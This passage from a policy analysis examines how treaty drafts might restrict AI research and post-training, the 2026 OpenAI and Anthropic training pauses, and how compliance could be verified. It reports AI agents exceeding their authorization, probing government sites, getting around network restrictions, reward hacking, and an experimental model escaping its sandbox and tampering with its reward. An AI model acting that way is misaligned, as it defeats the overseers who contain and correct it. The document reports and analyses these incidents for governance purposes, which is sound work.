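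The firm has learned nothing about how to train models, and its adapter would be of little use to anyone else. Classifying its fine-tuning as research would subject a very large number of businesses to rules meant for AI laboratories. The November agreement's exemption for specific applications should cover such fine-tuning, and both drafts seem to allow small training runs that use existing methods.

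But the firm's engineers might find that the standard loss function works badly on long contracts and write a better one. That is research by most definitions, and the improvement may help with any long document. A regulator could use the design of the services to separate such research from ordinary fine-tuning. Jobs that run a provider's standard algorithms on the customer's own data would need no permission, while jobs with custom loss functions would need a license above a certain amount of compute. Providers could apply this rule automatically, and small experiments by students and companies would remain legal.

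Such a rule would miss cases where the data matters most, as when DeepSeek distilled its own models' reasoning into Qwen2.5-32B by ordinary fine-tuning. A customer could upload a similar dataset to a service and call the project customization. A limit on compute would not help much either, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning run was well below the November agreement's reporting threshold.

The business purpose is an even weaker guide. Cursor customized a model for its customers just as the law firm would for its lawyers, but programming is a general skill that AI developers use to build their next models. An exemption for business use would therefore need to limit how widely the resulting abilities apply. The law firm could test its model on a few unrelated tasks before and after training to show that it had improved only at contracts. Cursor could not easily show such a narrow improvement for a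 model designed to write any kind of software.

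## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI paused more in September, after incidents in which AI agents in training or testing took unauthorized actions online. Both companies let a lot of other work continue. A company that pauses post-training has to decide which computing jobs to stop, so it needs a working definition of what the pause covers, as a treaty does.

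### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI first paused some inference. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the July incident the company stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A pause like this also stops reinforcement learning on tasks that need such tools, because the model generates its attempts by inference.

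Another pause that summer applied only to the use of a model. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after limited use revealed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed.

In the best-known pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning "on our latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended, and gave no start or end date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report (Condon, 2026), dates the pause to July.

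The wording limits the pause by type of training, how new the model is and whether the company plans to release it. The pause did not cover reinforcement learning on a model meant only for research, or any pre-training. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote in a September post that this "did not halt all research."

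OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Small runs were already proceeding in mid-August, before the largest restarted, so size alone can't explain which runs OpenAI held back. The deciding factor was presumably whether a run's environment met the new requirements.

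A separate rule slowed work on GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the recommended safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By August 18, some Astra training and evaluations met the stricter security standard, but a significant number of workloads were still paused. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

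This was in practice an effect test, applied to a model's abilities rather than a research project. OpenAI took 25 days, until September 1, to conclude that Astra met the threshold. The company could act before then because its policy let it treat a possible danger as a real one.

### Anthropic's pause of training environments

Anthropic paused only some of its training environments, the tasks and scoring software used in reinforcement learning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, says the pause covered higher-risk environments for models not yet released and lasted "several weeks". It gives no exact dates and doesn't estimate how much of the company's training those environments accounted for. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused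 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

By the end of August, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until people could review them, and others until the monitoring software was improved. Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for a short time, its own, but both had resumed by then.

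Anthropic had intervened in reinforcement learning twice earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, and restarted from an earlier copy of the weights. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, though training in them may have continued. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

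Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies regarded their training environments as a source of the trouble. Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Because the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, it shows that they can cause such behavior but not how much they contributed to the incidents. Anthropic thinks they were not the only cause.

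The treaty drafts of 2025 contain little about environments. Anthropic's pause suggests that a developer can list its environments and stop some while the rest continue. But sorting them was difficult for Anthropic even with full access. In the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

In its review, Anthropic also judged training environments by a different standard than a research ban would. An environment that scores answers correctly and teaches a model a great deal would pass the review but might be restricted under a treaty. Repairing a broken environment probably makes training more effective, so a pause for repairs could lead to more capable models later.

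### The September pause at OpenAI

On September 20, OpenAI stopped a training run after its agent got around the company's network restrictions. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was fixed and had tested the system further. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

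The sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, including pre-training. If it applies to the whole list, a pre-training run could have continued, since models don't use tools during pre-training. OpenAI's later account weakly supports the second reading, because it doesn't mention pre-training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1. The word "internal" suggests that the pause did not extend to customers.

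The eleven days in that headline began on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the single run. The public learned of the wider pause around September 25, less than a week before it ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, dates OpenAI's announcement of the restart to October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. Training resumed with internet access blocked.

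The same report describes the system involved in September as a research model. The summer pause covered only models intended for deployment, so the same wording might not have covered a research model. The September pause was defined by capability instead, so it applied whether or not a model was intended for deployment.

In late September OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Astra was not one of the models in the training pause, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

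### How the companies' lines differ from the treaty's

The table compares the stated scope of the pauses with the November agreement.

| Work | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | November agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reinforcement learning run on the newest model | Paused | Paused | Paused in higher-risk environments | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Running the newest model with code tools in research | Paused, then restored case by case | Paused | Some evaluations paused | Allowed for existing models |
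| Small run on an older model, established algorithm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed, with approval above 10²² FLOP |
| The same run with a much better new algorithm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Restricted as research |
| Research on prompts without tools | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

Neither company published the compute of the runs it paused. Cursor's post-training of Composer 2 apparently took at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so OpenAI's largest run was almost certainly above the agreement's limit for post-training. OpenAI could restart that run on August 28 because its security had improved, but under the agreement the run would still have been illegal without a special exception.

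Access to tools mattered a great deal to both companies because they were worried about what a model could reach while it ran. Neither treaty draft uses tool access to define restricted work. A long reinforcement learning run on mathematics may need no tools and still make a model much more capable, which the treaty's drafters want to prevent. OpenAI's pause on tool use, however, stopped some work with agent scaffolds, which the weights test would exempt. OpenAI could do this because the models were running on computers it controlled.

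The companies also defined the affected models in relative terms, such as "latest", "most capable" and "pre-release". These work inside a company where everyone knows the current models, but a treaty would need terms that different countries could apply consistently. One of OpenAI's new rules is closer to this because it names a reference model, requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule also covers all other inference with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. A treaty could also name a reference model, though officials would still have to judge whether a rival's model was as capable overall when it was better at some tasks and worse at others.

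None of the pauses restricted research itself. A researcher at either company could have invented a new algorithm, tried it on an older model and published the result without breaking the pause. The pauses are therefore useful examples of how to stop particular training runs, but they didn't test the treaty drafts' restrictions on research, which are the hardest part to apply.

### Why a lasting ban would be harder

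The longest of these pauses lasted several weeks, so most researchers could wait or do something else. A ban lasting years would give them a reason to look for permitted substitutes, such as better scaffolds or many small training runs. Nobody can tell from an eleven-day pause how much of the lost progress these substitutes would recover.

Each company also decided for itself what its pause covered, knew what was running on its own chips and could change the rules whenever they proved impractical. Its managers had no reason to look for loopholes. A government would have to apply its rules to developers who might want to evade them and who know more about their work than the inspectors do. Outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' accounts. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported in October on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but had not verified the repairs.

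The purpose was also different, since the companies paused in order to continue more safely and resumed once they judged their safeguards good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. The pauses fit that description, so they are weak evidence about an agreement meant to hold capabilities down even when individual runs are secure.

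Competitors were free to keep training during the pauses. A forum discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic supports pacing across the field, which it says should be verifiable and requires coordination between government and industry. It distinguishes this from decisions inside one company, and its own pauses were decisions of that kind. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

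### From pauses to standing conditions

After September, OpenAI began turning its emergency measures into conditions for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

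*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into effect when it published them.

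The veto resembles the November agreement's requirement that both American and Chinese inspectors approve a training run, except that here everyone with a veto works for the developer. The guidelines also single out reinforcement learning, which the agreement treats as one of several kinds of post-training. That choice makes sense for a company whose recent trouble arose largely in reinforcement learning and testing, but a rule meant to limit capability would also have to cover distillation.

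OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

OpenAI has since asked for similar conditions across the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the website ai-today.org, describes a proposal under which, each time their models reached an agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It did not specify the thresholds but suggested measuring progress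 partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity would be a natural measure for pre-training because it measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training optimizes. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and a scaffold leaves the model's perplexity unchanged. The other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would therefore have to detect most of the gains from post-training and inference-time methods.

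## Checking compliance when the work needs little compute

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their own reinforcement learning because they controlled the chips, and outside inspectors could in principle watch the same chips. But the Berkeley group's Countdown experiment cost about $30, and Land built his ARC-AGI-2 system without access to any model's weights. A government that banned such work would need a way to detect it other than watching chips. How much it would miss depends partly on how much compute people need to discover a better method, which can be far less than they need to train a leading model with it.

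### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, including some inherited from earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the capacity of the researchers' hardware in operations per second.

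The number of operations an experiment takes can be a poor guide to how much hardware it uses. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took almost no operations but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations, like ZeRO, needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

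Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of around 10²¹ FLOP, the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Eight H100s perform 10²¹ operations in about 35 hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The November agreement lets people keep twice as many chips outside inspected facilities and requires reports only for runs ten times as large. Researchers could therefore have developed about half of these innovations without reporting a run or using an inspected cluster.

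The estimates include only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, so developers used more compute than estimated. But researchers working under a cap would try to use less, so the estimates aren't the minimum needed either. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He found that among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued until 2028, the median would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap would then slow research much more. But this extrapolates a trend from a few dozen papers, some with missing data.

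The study excludes post-training. Barnett thought that post-training experiments might need less compute, but warned that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. A new prompt may take only a user's time, and the experiments comparing GRPO with GEPA took little compute. Khatri and colleagues needed far more to find out which reinforcement learning recipes keep working at larger scale.

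### Four ways to check, and what each could see

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, without deciding what the ban should cover. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five target declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some of the 28 are familiar, such as interviews, auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. Four of the newer ones matter most for post-training and inference.

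In AI-assisted code review, a model screens an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only signs of a violation, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not have to read trade secrets, but they would need to know that the model had reviewed everything and that nobody could fool it.

To look for novel methods in training, inspectors review the code for runs on monitored chips and check that every algorithm was already known or has no bearing on frontier AI. The whitelist in the November agreement would work this way in practice. Such a review could expose research done elsewhere, because people who discover a method on a few chips often need a large cluster to get its full benefit. Scher cites developers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so serious researchers also have to run larger tests.

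Inference monitoring runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on prompts, tool calls and outputs. AI companies already use classifiers to detect some prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to those uses, but very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring was complete.

The fourth method restricts chips to running approved models. Scher thinks a list of permitted models makes more sense than a list of banned ones, since nobody can rule out that a given model can do restricted research. Each chip would have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is copy protection for digital media, which has a poor record.

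The table applies these four methods to a declared laboratory, a service that fine-tunes models for customers, and a person working alone.

| Method | AI laboratory | Fine-tuning service | Person with one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code, experiment logs and research notes | The provider's code, but not programs on customers' computers | Nothing |
| Review of training | Algorithms used on monitored chips | Customers' data, loss functions and requested computations | Nothing |
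| Inference monitoring | Prompts, tool calls and outputs | Text that customers generate on the service | Prompts sent to a hosted model, but nothing from a model run at home |
| Approved models | Which model each monitored chip runs | Which base models and adapters are in use | Nothing on ordinary hardware |

Inspectors with access to nearly everything at a laboratory might find a new loss function on the day an engineer wrote it, but not know whether it would bring a "significant" gain. A list of approved models would also miss most inference-time methods, since a model with a better scaffold is still the same model. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained capability gains and investigating any that appear. These tests would detect improvements in scaffolds only if evaluators ran the model inside the scaffold that the laboratory actually uses. GPT-6 Astra's results with two different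 scaffolds show how much evaluators could otherwise miss.

Every job at a fine-tuning service produces a model that is not on the list. Officials would have to either approve each adapter separately, which would end most customization, or approve a base model together with anything customers make from it by permitted methods. The second option would not stop distillation. Scher proposes reviewing the training data as well, for example with software that detects AI-written text. But methods for proving which data went into a model need more research, and companies use AI-written text for many harmless purposes.

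Inspectors could see very little of what a person working alone does, and small clusters of chips would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher considers eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and many people who test prompts or write scaffolds don't own any.

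Whistleblowing depends less on the amount of hardware involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work if development were spread over fairly small clusters. It adds that a rough account of an organization's total compute can't verify what kind of development the compute was used for. Whistleblowers are most useful against companies and secret state projects, because these need staff. A hobbyist working alone has no colleagues who could report the work, and by the time officials read about a new prompt online, it is too late to stop it from spreading.

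### How much a ban could deter

A law can change behavior even when officials rarely detect violations. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if countries made it illegal. Most companies would stop, investors would withdraw, and many researchers would not risk prison. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

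Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, calculates how much such a reduction could delay a violator. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a violator with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. If research effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, catching up would take about 22 years.

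Progress would probably slow by less than that. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing 90% of them might not eliminate 90% of the discoveries. AI systems could also replace some of the missing people. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and software is harder to find than a team of scientists. His estimate also concerns frontier research, so it gives little idea of how many people would stop improving prompts, which many of them don't think of as research.

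### Exempting methods that leave the weights unchanged

The simplest response is to leave prompts, scaffolds and search out of the ban. A rule against improving them would mostly affect people who publish their results or use a hosted model, while those working privately could carry on. In the United States, a ban on publishing prompts would also face serious free-speech objections. Letting people publish freely also helps governments learn sooner what existing models can do.

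A moratorium would stop only some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. It would stop large pre-training runs and much of the compute-heavy post-training, but people could keep improving scaffolds, prompts, verifiers, and the tools and databases that agents use.

Nobody knows how much the exempt methods would add. Better scaffolds made little difference in coding tests but a large difference on the ARC games. The easiest improvements may come first, and some designs, such as large teams of agents, may not work well until models improve. Developers also need to run inference to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow them.

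Governments could allow for these gains by setting the training limit lower. Let D be the training compute at which a model becomes dangerous with today's methods, g the factor by which permitted research raises effective compute each year, and t the number of years the limit has to last. The limit must then be below

D / gᵗ

If D is 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit has to last five years, the limit must be below 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP when g is 2 and 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP when g is 3. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave such a buffer. Carlsmith suggests that compute rules could instead become stricter over time as algorithms improve.

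The limit could also be based on how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous level. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, governments might want two or three years, since they would probably detect a violation late and need time to respond.

However, nobody knows D, and a lower limit would not affect models that developers have already trained. Governments could order companies to delete the strongest ones, but in *The Closing Window* Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and a top open-weight model takes up only about a terabyte. A buffer would therefore be most useful if governments set it before developers trained the models it was meant to prevent.

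### Including them and relying on law and norms

Under a second approach, governments would ban every method that makes general-purpose models more capable, and accept that they could not detect most private violations. Scher and colleagues write that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and suggest that countries begin by restricting funding and publication. Without money, colleagues or journals, few people could make a career of improving AI. A private discovery would also do less harm than a published one, because fewer people could build on it.

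Scientists have accepted such limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Governments can also offer researchers other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

Both examples involved small professions whose members understood the danger of their work. The people who improve prompts include players, office workers and programmers, and most would see nothing wrong with it. The approach seems more promising for reinforcement learning algorithms, since the people who develop them usually know they are doing AI research and often need an employer's chips.

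Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a committed government could deter research on better algorithms within its own borders. But he thinks it would be much harder for the United States, say, to confirm that China had no secret program, and China would presumably find it just as hard to check the United States. He thinks compute controls could still make a pause of a few years workable, but hidden progress in algorithms might cause a pause lasting decades to fail.

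### Leaving research free and limiting models

A third approach would regulate which models companies may run or release, but leave research unrestricted. Barnett gives a strong argument for acting before release. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once the weights are public, it may be practically impossible to stop people from using the model. Officials could concentrate on the few companies that make such models and would not have to judge anyone's ideas.

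Under this approach, officials have to approve a model before anyone knows what later discoveries, such as chain-of-thought prompting, will add to it. Unrestricted research would also make dangerous models cheaper to train until smaller groups could afford them. Barnett therefore doesn't fully support the approach. He expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

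One compromise is to limit the compute that companies use for research. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes an annual cap for each company, with a rising tax on use just below the cap and a separate cap on single training runs. The aim is to slow progress without stopping companies, startups and academics from doing research, which would have major downsides. A cap on final training runs alone would leave most experiments untouched, because those runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to one estimate for a single company.

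Officials would still have to decide which computing counts as research. felipecalerof would count any computing that a company controls if the results help its research and development, but admits that cases such as synthetic data are unclear. A cap on each company would also slow only the leaders, and published discoveries would still help everyone. Barnett's 36 innovations suggest that such a cap would delay large-scale tests more than it would prevent discoveries.

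For a pause of a few years, exempting inference-time methods and setting a cautious training limit seems the easiest of these approaches to defend, because it depends least on detecting private work. Even small annual gains add up over a longer pause, which strengthens the case for also restricting new training algorithms at companies and large clusters, where inspectors can see them.

### Privacy

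Inference monitoring would expose the conversations of far more people than the researchers it is meant to find. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 involves restricted research. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would find 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flagged conversations would be innocent, and many would presumably be about ordinary programming. The provider would have to ignore them, run a second automatic check or have people read them.

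Monitoring home computers would be worse. Scher and colleagues doubt that it is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They use this as an argument for restricting research now, before better algorithms make home computers dangerous. Carlsmith raises a similar objection to the research ban. Being highly confident that nobody was running a secret project would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary", and scarier than monitoring chips.

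Defenders of the agreement point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They propose narrow powers, shared control between countries and public reporting. Automated reviews could also report only violations. Scher and colleagues add that unrestricted development may be the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This risk is a reason to accept some monitoring of large developers, but it doesn't justify reading everyone's prompts if a training limit would provide most of the same protection.

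### Lost work

A broad ban would also stop improvements that most people want, such as more reliable agents and cheaper ways to run existing models. The November agreement exempts research on specific applications, but those applications often depend on general tools. Researchers unsure of the rules might abandon permitted projects. Scher suggests they register plans in advance and get a quick, partly automated decision, though he acknowledges the later effects of research are hard to predict.

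Supporters of a halt reply that the benefits of more advanced AI would only be delayed. Carlsmith considers when a delay would be worthwhile under ideal conditions. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at around 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he calculates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is quite achievable for at least the first few years of delay. The calculation supports delaying dangerous systems, but not banning a scaffold that would add little to the danger.

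### Selective enforcement

If millions of people break a rule and officials can detect only a few, the officials choose whom to punish. They would most easily find academics who publish and customers of hosted services, and might never find someone working privately. A government could also use the rule against critics or business rivals. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks of his mechanisms. Penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms of American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent.

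The same problem arises between countries. The November agreement allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centers, and its drafters admit that other countries may see this as unfair. Scher suggests two safeguards: a researcher's home country could oversee interviews with foreign inspectors, and an international judge, appointed with that country's consent, could approve searches. The treaty banning chemical weapons goes further by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection that the other country can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

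These safeguards would work best for a limited number of declared laboratories, whose staff would know the rules and could appeal a decision. They would do little to protect a programmer whom the police suspect of improving a prompt. To prove the offense, investigators would probably have to search the programmer's computer, and a court would then have to decide whether the new prompt had made a general-purpose model significantly more capable.
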